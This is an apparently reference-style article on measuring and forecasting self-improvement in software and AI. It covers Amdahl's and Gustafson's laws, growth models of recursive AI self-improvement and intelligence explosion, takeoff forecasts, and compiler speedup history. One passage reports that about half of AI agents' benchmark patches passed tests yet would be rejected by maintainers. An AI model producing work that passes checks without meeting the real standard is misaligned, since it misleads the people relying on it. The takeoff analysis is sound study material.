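# Measured and predicted rates of self-improvement in software and AI systems

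## Speedups, rates of improvement and how they are compared

A self-improving system is one whose output helps improve its next version. The term covers four processes, in ordinary programs as well as AI. A program can optimise itself. For example, a compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor, can compile its own source code to make itself faster. A language model can train on its own output, usually after a check has removed wrong answers. An AI agent can edit its own code, which mostly means its scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An organisation can use its AI to build the next one, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself*. A translation tool that makes lawyers faster is not self-improving, because nothing the lawyers produce is used to improve the tool.

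Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a loop in which a system helps make a better successor, which then helps make the next one. Another round does not guarantee a further gain. A compiler that has compiled itself once gains nothing from a second pass, because the same program translates the same source in the same way. An AI company can hope for more from each round, but a round takes months and also depends on staff, chips and trial runs. Comparing such different loops requires specifying what became faster and by how much.

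### Four quantities

A local speedup is how many times faster one step of a process becomes, while an end-to-end speedup is how many times faster the whole process becomes, from start to usable result. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reported a local speedup of up to 50-fold in one selected part of the work, producing checked code that describes a circuit. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on AI in hardware design, warns that vendors' figures of this kind do not measure an equal cut in the time it takes to deliver a chip.

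A rate of improvement is how much a performance measure rises per unit of time, for instance benchmark points per year. The acceleration factor is the present rate divided by an earlier, baseline rate. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Anthropic has a safety threshold at the compression of "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which is an acceleration factor of 2.

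The fourth quantity is a rate that keeps rising. The acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. In the growth models that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews, once research is fully automated, this depends on whether one per cent more research effort raises efficiency by more than one per cent.

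People mix up a jump and a higher rate more easily than one might expect. Take four invented systems with these yearly scores:

| Year | Steady | One-time jump | Higher rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 122 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 140 | 137 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 156 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 180 | 180 |

The system with the jump gains 30 points in year 3 and then returns to its earlier rate of 10 a year, which leaves it permanently 20 points ahead of the steady system. The system with the higher rate gains 20 points every year from year 3 on. Both reach 160 in year 4, so an analyst who averages over years 2 to 4 finds a gain of 20 points a year, and hence an acceleration factor of 2, for both. For the system with the jump, that factor results only from the choice of window. The system in the last column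 is level with the higher-rate system at 180 in year 5, but its yearly gains are still growing (10, 12, 15, 19, 24).

Real series can combine these shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several curves whose slope keeps increasing also did well, so the data do not establish which shape is right.

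Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used. One of Epoch AI's measures was the logarithm of the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, the yearly gain in hours keeps rising, but the logarithm rises at a constant rate.

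### From a faster step to a faster process

The standard way to calculate an end-to-end speedup from a local one comes from Amdahl (1967), which argued against the view that computing would advance only by joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were for data housekeeping, which had to run sequentially. A dedicated machine might cut this housekeeping by a factor of two, but was very unlikely to cut it by three. Even if a separate processor handled the housekeeping, throughput therefore could not exceed five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper has no equations, but the formula now called Amdahl's law can be derived from its argument in one line of algebra.

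Let a process take time T, and let a share f of that time go on one step. The step becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. The new time is (1 − f)T + fT/s, and the old time divided by the new one is the end-to-end speedup:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without limit, the second term vanishes and S approaches 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding 8 times faster. Coding then takes 5 hours and the whole cycle takes 65, a speedup of 100/65 = 1.54. Even if coding were instant, the cycle would still take 60 hours, so faster coding alone could never give a speedup above 1.67. In Wang's example, making a step that takes a fifth of the time 20 times faster gives an overall speedup of only 1.235, with a ceiling of 1.25.

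A second improvement of the same kind saves much less time. If coding becomes another 8 times faster, it shrinks from 5 hours to under 40 minutes and the cycle from 65 hours to about 60.6, a further speedup of 1.07. Making the other 60 hours of work 1.3 times faster would save nearly 14 hours. This is an obstacle for self-improving systems, because repeatedly speeding up the same step soon yields little further gain.

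If every cycle adds 10 points to some score and cycles become 1.54 times as fast, the rate of improvement rises 1.54-fold and then stays at that level. It keeps rising only if each cycle makes the next one shorter or more productive, and it falls if the easy gains are made first and later cycles add less.

### What the formula assumes

Amdahl's law assumes that the workload is the same before and after the speedup, meaning the same cycle with the same code in it. It also assumes that each step's share of the original time is known, that only the chosen step changes, and that the steps run one after another without overlap.

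When tasks overlap, the formula can overstate or understate the time saved. If a 50-hour experiment runs on the cluster while a researcher spends 40 hours writing its analysis code, faster coding saves no time, because the experiment takes longer. Wang makes the same point about a design that was already waiting for its review slot. But faster coding might also let a team start an experiment earlier and do more of the work in parallel, which saves time that the formula does not count.

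Speeding up one step can also lengthen others. An agent can produce more candidate designs than engineers can inspect, and Wang notes that the rate of accepted changes may then fall even as the rate of candidates rises. In the 100-hour cycle, ten extra hours of review would reduce the speedup from 1.54 to 1.33. Similarly, Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory would perform about 1.8 times as well as one, because each would sometimes have to wait for the other.

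The fixed workload drew the best-known objection. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories in which the sequential share was only 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. On 1,024 processors Amdahl's formula then allows a speedup of roughly 110 to 200. The Sandia group got between 1,016 and 1,021. They had not run the old problem faster. They had run a bigger one, and Gustafson argued that this is what people do with a more powerful machine: they refine the grid or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long one processor would have needed for the enlarged job. If s′ and p′ are the sequential and parallel shares of time on the new machine, and N is the number of processors, the answer is

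scaled speedup = s′ + p′ × N

In the research cycle example, the team still works 100 hours per cycle, with 40 hours spent coding at 8 times the old speed and 60 on everything else. At the old speed, the same work would have taken 320 + 60 = 380 hours, so the scaled speedup is 3.8, compared with 1.54 from Amdahl's formula.

The two formulas do not contradict each other. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* attributes the apparent conflict to confusion over which running time the sequential share refers to. In its example, a job on ten processors spends 60% of its time on sequential work. With 60%, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6 and Gustafson's gives 4.6. But 60% is the share after the speedup. On a single processor, the same sequential work would fill only 13% of the time, and with 13% Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. Likewise, coding in the enlarged research cycle would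 have filled 320 of the 380 hours, or 84% rather than 40%.

Whether the extra work is valuable remains in dispute. A finer grid improves a simulation, but eight times as much code does not necessarily improve research, and the figure of 3.8 counts every added hour's worth of code at full value. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) accepts Gustafson's reply for routine tasks, because people with AI agents can do more of them in the same time, but argues that solving new problems still depends on human thought, which adding agents does not speed up.

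Evidence from Anthropic suggests that people do enlarge the workload. The company reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considered a case in which coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and every piece of research needs code and other work in a fixed proportion. Code output could then at most double, however fast coding became, because the other work would take up all the researcher's time. If coding used to fill a share f of the time, the cap is 1/(1 − f), the same as Amdahl's ceiling. An eightfold rise is inconsistent with Kwa's assumptions, provided the lines of code are comparable.

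Kwa then let the mix vary. In the simplest economic model of two inputs, output rises with code to the power of coding's old share of time, which was half, so 8 times the code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the research per person. This is an uplift, meaning how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Kwa's central guess is lower, around 2.5, because AI-written code may be wordier and people now write things they would not have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. The company's research would speed up by less than the uplift because it also needs computing power. Using a rough weighting that gives labour a little over half the influence, Kwa estimates that an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast.

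### The realised share

To say how much of a predicted gain turned up in practice, one can divide the gain observed by the gain predicted. In time saved, with T₀ for the time before the change, T₁ for the time observed after it and Tₚ for the time predicted, this is

realised share = (T₀ − T₁) / (T₀ − Tₚ)

Suppose Amdahl's law predicted that the 100-hour cycle would fall to 65 hours, but it falls only to 80. The team has saved 20 of the expected 35 hours, a realised share of 57%. The share exceeds 100% if the team saves more time than predicted, and it is negative if the cycle gets longer.

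This percentage is less firm than it looks, because it depends on the prediction, the unit and the baseline. If the naive prediction had been that the whole cycle would become 8 times faster, taking 12.5 hours, the same result would be only 23% of the predicted saving. Measured as speedup above 1, the gain is 0.25 out of a predicted 0.54, or 46%, although the hours are the same. If an older AI tool had already cut the cycle to 90 hours, the new tool saved 10 hours of a possible 25, or 40%.

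Rates of improvement are also hard to compare when their baselines differ. METR estimated an acceleration factor of 1.9 at Anthropic relative to the company's own pace before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That figure cannot be compared directly with a threshold whose baseline is 2018–2024.

The choice of end point is probably the largest source of error in these comparisons, because it is easy to stop timing too early. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes it examined, which AI agents had written for a benchmark of real software faults and which had all passed the automatic tests. Timing that ends when the tests pass therefore credits the agent with work that someone still has to redo. Wang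 would stop timing only when a responsible reviewer accepts the change, and would still count attempts that are never accepted. Even then, two teams' results are comparable only if both teams accept work to the same standard.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment by METR, specifies all of these choices. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned Claude model, either the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8. The baseline is work with an older AI model, so the figure does not measure how either group compares with people who have no AI. The unit is active human time, which excludes hours when only the machine is busy. The end point is a particular score on a single script.

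## What theory and forecasters predict about self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for runaway self-improvement in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also outdo them at designing machines. Its successor would be an even better designer, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

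The argument leaves out the premise that each improvement must not be too much harder to find than the last. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10% faster at design work, and each further 10% takes twice as much work as the one before. The successor needs 1.8 years for the next step, and the machine after that needs 3.3 years. Progress slows down even though each machine is a better designer than its predecessor.

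*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes this premise part of its definition: self-improvement is recursive only if successors can make comparable further improvements with less work. The paper adds that progress can accelerate in calendar time even when each advance takes more work, provided that enough people and computers are added. A rising rate of improvement is therefore weak evidence for Good's mechanism unless one also knows how quickly people and computers were added.

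### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Economists have a standard way to express how much harder improvements become. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, research labour produces new ideas, and the existing stock of ideas makes the next ones easier or harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the model to AI. With constant exponents it is

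Ȧ = θ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ȧ is how much A rises per unit of time, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities, so one per cent more labour raises Ȧ by λ per cent, and one per cent more efficiency raises Ȧ by φ per cent.

Dividing Ȧ by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to A^(φ − 1) if the number of researchers stays fixed. Growth speeds up only if φ is above 1. If φ is 0.5, for instance, a fourfold rise in efficiency doubles Ȧ but halves the growth rate. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put φ well below 1, so steady progress in those industries has required ever more research effort.

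AI opens a second route. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort that finds the next algorithms. Let R stand for total research effort, which combines people, AI systems doing research, and experiment compute (the computing power spent on trial runs). It takes the place of L in the formula. Let c be the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and e the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The effects along the chain multiply, so the growth rate of efficiency rises of its own accord if

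φ + λ × c × e > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive when φ is below 1, gives the form that Cunningham and colleagues use:

λ/(1 − φ) × c × e > 1

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, and it can be measured without knowing λ or φ. Growth in research effort, R, raises the growth rate of efficiency, A, in proportion to λ times the growth rate of R. The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it in proportion to (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, these two effects cancel, so the fraction equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

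AI can fulfil this condition before it does all the research, and it can do all the research without fulfilling it.

### The calibration and how easily it flips

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year and assume that research effort does too, because staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, with each rate expressed as the logarithm of the yearly factor, which gives ln 3 / ln 3.

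They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. They define capability as e^ECI, so each additional point is the same proportional gain. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. If doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute, the last elasticity is also about 6.5.

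The condition becomes 1 × c × 6.5 > 1, so c must exceed 0.154, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, and self-sustaining acceleration requires 1. Reaching 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift over those 16 points.

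But the threshold depends heavily on the return to research, and estimates of efficiency growth range up to tenfold a year. Keeping the elasticity of 6.5 and changing only the growth rates gives these thresholds:

| Efficiency growth per year | Effort growth per year | Return to research | Required gain in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 7-fold | 3-fold | 1.77 | 9% |
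| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.43 | 11% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort still grows only threefold, 9% per point is more than enough and the conclusion reverses. At that rate of effort growth, the break-even is roughly sevenfold growth in efficiency. However, it is questionable to pair a recent efficiency estimate with an older estimate of effort growth. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In the last row, effort grows fivefold and 9% is again too low.

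The 9% is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely an overestimate, and they point out that research effort rises by less than the uplift. Under Kwa's rough weighting of labour and compute, a fourfold uplift would multiply research effort by about 2.1. This works out to 5% per ECI point, which is below every threshold in the table.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points were probably worth more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues write that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calibration also omits the slower loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. On these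 numbers, AI progress probably did not sustain its own acceleration over this period, but a twofold error in one input would overturn that conclusion.

### Labour and experiment compute

A loop that passes the test today can still weaken, because c may change. Much depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit on output.

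For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Cognitive labour would rise 900-fold, but the researchers expected experiment compute to be a likely bottleneck. The effect of the extra labour depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two start with equal weight and compute stays fixed, the standard formula gives 300 times the research effort when σ is 2.58, 30 times when σ is 1, only twice as much when σ is 0.5, and no increase when σ is 0.

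Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for an AI that can fully replace human researchers on a fixed stock of chips. With λ and φ as above, and γ for the weight of compute, growth becomes explosive if

- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ equals 1
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1

The last requirement is very hard to meet. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

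They then tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the price of compute relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Their first specification gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use 2.58% more compute per employee. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. Trial runs close to the size of the leading models grow as those models do, so a company with more compute may not be able to run more of them. After controlling for the size of training runs, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements. This specification therefore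 makes an explosion implausible, while the first supports one using the same 27 yearly observations.

The data cannot show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. If the true ratio was constant but different, their estimates would change little, but if it changed over time, both would be biased. The second would be biased more, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The level is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

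Compute for the final training run can also limit progress. The calibration treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, but some algorithmic advances help mainly in very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms that need more compute than is available add nothing until compute increases. They also suggest that this limit could ease, since researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

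### Growth spurts

AI may speed up research on some algorithms and not on others. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two processes that training cannot do without, only one of which AI helps to improve. If the costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A follows from the efficiencies A₁ and A₂ of the parts:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If each of the two processes uses 50 units of compute and AI makes the second one ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A further tenfold improvement lowers it only to 50.5, because the second process accounts for just 9% of the 55 units. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law, with compute in place of time. AI-driven progress looks impressive when measured after the first improvement, but it then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other process.

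A spurt can also end when it reaches a natural limit. Low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in the design of new architectures. They also think a lasting acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is possible without much improvement in abilities outside AI research, because those abilities may depend on data that better algorithms do not supply.

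### Delay in the loop

A better model does not help research until someone has trained, tested and deployed it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a model otherwise close to the one above. He defines a reproduction number, by analogy with the spread of a disease:

R_AI = χ × a / σ_f

The gain a is how strongly a rise in capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives review, integration and training. In the denominator, σ_f (Burtsev's σ) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next when R_AI is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

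More staff or chips make every cycle more productive, but in this model they leave the reproduction number, R_AI, unchanged. They also cannot raise the growth rate of an initial advantage above ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ is the delay. With an R_AI of 2 and a delay of six months, an advantage can at best double every six months, however much research the company does in between.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with a delay of half a year. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad human-level competence, halfway between present capability and a fixed ceiling, and superintelligence at 80% of the way. The peak values below follow from his formula:

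| Scenario | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24-year baseline comes from surveys of experts, but the strengths of feedback and the position of the ceiling are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The simulation is more useful for showing that speed depends little on whether feedback crosses the threshold of 1. Feedback that never comes near the threshold still shortens the second interval by 19 years, and feedback that barely crosses it, then drops back below it before AGI, shortens the interval by 60 years. The rate of progress is also a poor guide to whether a company is above or below the threshold, because a loop that has only just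 crossed it looks much like ordinary acceleration.

The threshold can apply to an industry as well as to a single laboratory. If laboratories learn enough from one another, the industry as a whole can be self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is.

### Explosion or friction

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the most detailed case that self-improvement would accelerate even as each gain becomes harder to find. It assumes that AI can do all AI research and that the stock of hardware stays fixed, and it starts with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes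 only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The total time then stays below 8 months however many doublings are added, so progress in the toy model becomes infinite by that point.

An explosion requires each doubling of software to take less than twice as much research effort as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this as r > 1, where r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This is a special case of Cunningham and colleagues' condition. On fixed hardware, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so c × e equals 1 and the condition depends only on the return to research. Their calibration sets that return at 1, which would put a fully automated laboratory exactly at the threshold.

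Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is higher, about 1 to 4. They start from efficiency trends in several fields of computing and adjust upwards for kinds of progress that those trends miss. However, if experiments carry half the weight in research and σ is 1, r has to exceed 2, which is well inside their range. They also acknowledge that computing power grew throughout the years their data cover, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from more hardware.

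Eth and Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, this doesn't hold for experiments close to the size of the leading models, because those models grow as fast as the algorithms improve. Eth and Davidson answer that researchers can use small runs in place of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But reducing the size of experiments by a constant factor multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, and in Whitfill and Wu's model it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, and neither paper gives evidence on whether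 they would.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued for the opposite outcome in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors and expects a large step forward in 2026, but he also expects friction to grow with scale. Agents are good at improving a single metric, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and people don't always find a model with lower error more useful. Each additional agent run in parallel helps less, because similar models propose similar solutions and someone has to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Managers will also still decide which projects get computing resources worth billions of dollars.

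Eth and Davidson ask what follows once AI can do everything a researcher does. Lambert disagrees partly about that starting point, since he doubts that AI will replace top researchers any time soon. The frictions he describes would keep c small, but they do not show that r is below 1. His expectation that progress will look more linear than exponential is hard to score because he does not say on what scale. His clearest prediction is that automated engineering will bring fixed improvements in the rate of experimentation, which in the previous section's terms means a higher rate rather than a rising one.

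The two outcomes may look alike at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before the slowdown became obvious. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Effective compute combines growth in training compute with growth in algorithmic efficiency. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, whether its growth would accelerate by a factor of 3. This meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would rise by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts'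 median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

Progress that is "three times as fast" requires far more than tripling the annual growth factor. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or about 3 million-fold in six years. Achieving the same growth in two years requires effective compute to grow about 1,700-fold a year.

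METR also asked for the probability assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Even under this assumption, the typical forecaster thought the threefold acceleration was unlikely to happen in time. The sample was tiny, some participants may have understood the terms differently, and a hypothetical panel of experts would have to judge the outcome because no single benchmark covers such a wide range of capability.

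Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expected much more. Their forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. They use a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help that equal one week with it:

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
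| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 | assumed for March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The forecasts cover how quickly the later milestones would follow if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it would make coding about 100 times faster, but they expect algorithmic progress to be only five times faster because teams would still wait for experiments and discuss what to try next. They estimate that human researchers working alone would need 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third. Multipliers of 25 and 250 shorten that to about four months, so the forecast depends on both figures being roughly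 right, and both rest largely on judgement.

A progress multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, not to AI progress as a whole. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute fourfold, then making algorithmic progress 5 times faster would make effective compute grow 2.8 times as fast. On the same assumptions, METR's threefold acceleration would require a multiplier of 5.5. The superhuman coder alone would fall just short of that, and the next milestone would easily exceed it if the speedup lasted long enough.

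AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later published the *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. A significant part of the change came from the group expecting smaller speedups before full automation.

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised his estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly below 30% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). One reason was AI's performance on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. A month later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance to a similar event by the same date, an AI system that could build its own successor without help.

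These probabilities are for automation, not acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, also by Greenblatt, estimated that AI had made research engineering 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast by the spring. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* had concluded that even systems able to complete self-contained eight-hour engineering tasks were unlikely to speed up overall progress enough to bring later milestones much closer.

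Forecasters have sometimes underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* found that the software predictions for 2026 its author had made on 14 January were much too conservative a month later. In a June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The superforecasters therefore expected faster progress in capability, although those in METR's pilot had been the more sceptical group about acceleration.

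Accurate short-term forecasts do not show who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups agree on much of what benchmarks will show next year but disagree about what follows from those results.

Interviews with 25 researchers point to the same division. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 at several universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for a study published by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about when this would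 happen and what would follow. According to The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the study's author, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". Neither the interviews nor the statement includes a numerical estimate of how much faster progress would then become.

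## Performance measurements of ordinary software

Few forecasts about automated AI research can be checked yet, but ordinary software has a much longer record of predicted and actual speedups. Programmers have worked on making programs faster since the 1950s, and running time is easier to measure than research output. The record also includes simple cases of self-improvement, in which a program speeds itself up while it runs.

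### Compilers

An optimising compiler rewrites a program so that it runs faster and still gives the same results. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. According to *On Proebsting's Law* (zeux, 2022), this means that someone who upgrades their compiler after 18 years can expect the same code to run twice as fast on the same hardware. When Proebsting made this proposal, hardware was improving by about 60% a year.

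In a rough calculation, Proebsting assumed that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a program four times as fast, and that researchers had worked on optimisation for 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, so each doubling took 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, measured the speedup on two standard sets of benchmark programs. On eight programs that mainly use whole numbers, such as a file compressor and a Go player, optimised code ran 3.3 times as fast as unoptimised code on average. On nine scientific programs, the average was 8.1. If research began in 1955, these ratios imply a doubling about every 26 years for the first group and every 15 years for the second.

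The scientific figure is the weaker of the two. Two of the nine programs became about 17 times as fast, which raises the average. The median speedup is 5.9, which implies a doubling every 17.6 years, very close to Proebsting's guess. Scott also took the optimised timings from the manufacturer but compiled the unoptimised versions with a different compiler, GNU Fortran, so part of the ratio may reflect a difference between compilers.

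The experiment compares code with and without optimisation at a single date, then spreads the gap over the age of the field, so neither ratio measures change over time. Even with optimisation switched off, the whole-number programs benefited from techniques that the earliest compilers lacked, so the total gain since 1955 was probably larger. An average over 45 years also cannot show whether progress was continuing at the end. Another method is to time successive releases of one compiler. Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) considered 25 years of such timings for gcc, a widely used free compiler, and concluded that they reveal nothing useful.

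A language whose programs start out far slower than the hardware allows has more room to improve than one with a mature compiler. For example, 17 years of work on the Racket language made one small program that draws the Mandelbrot set run 15.7 times as fast with nearly the same code, a doubling every 4.3 years.

Proebsting suggested that researchers should perhaps work on programmers' productivity instead. The computer scientist Bill Pugh replied that nobody would give up a 3.3-fold speedup that was already available. Both can be right, because a low yearly rate of improvement can add up to a large gain over time.

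### Algorithms

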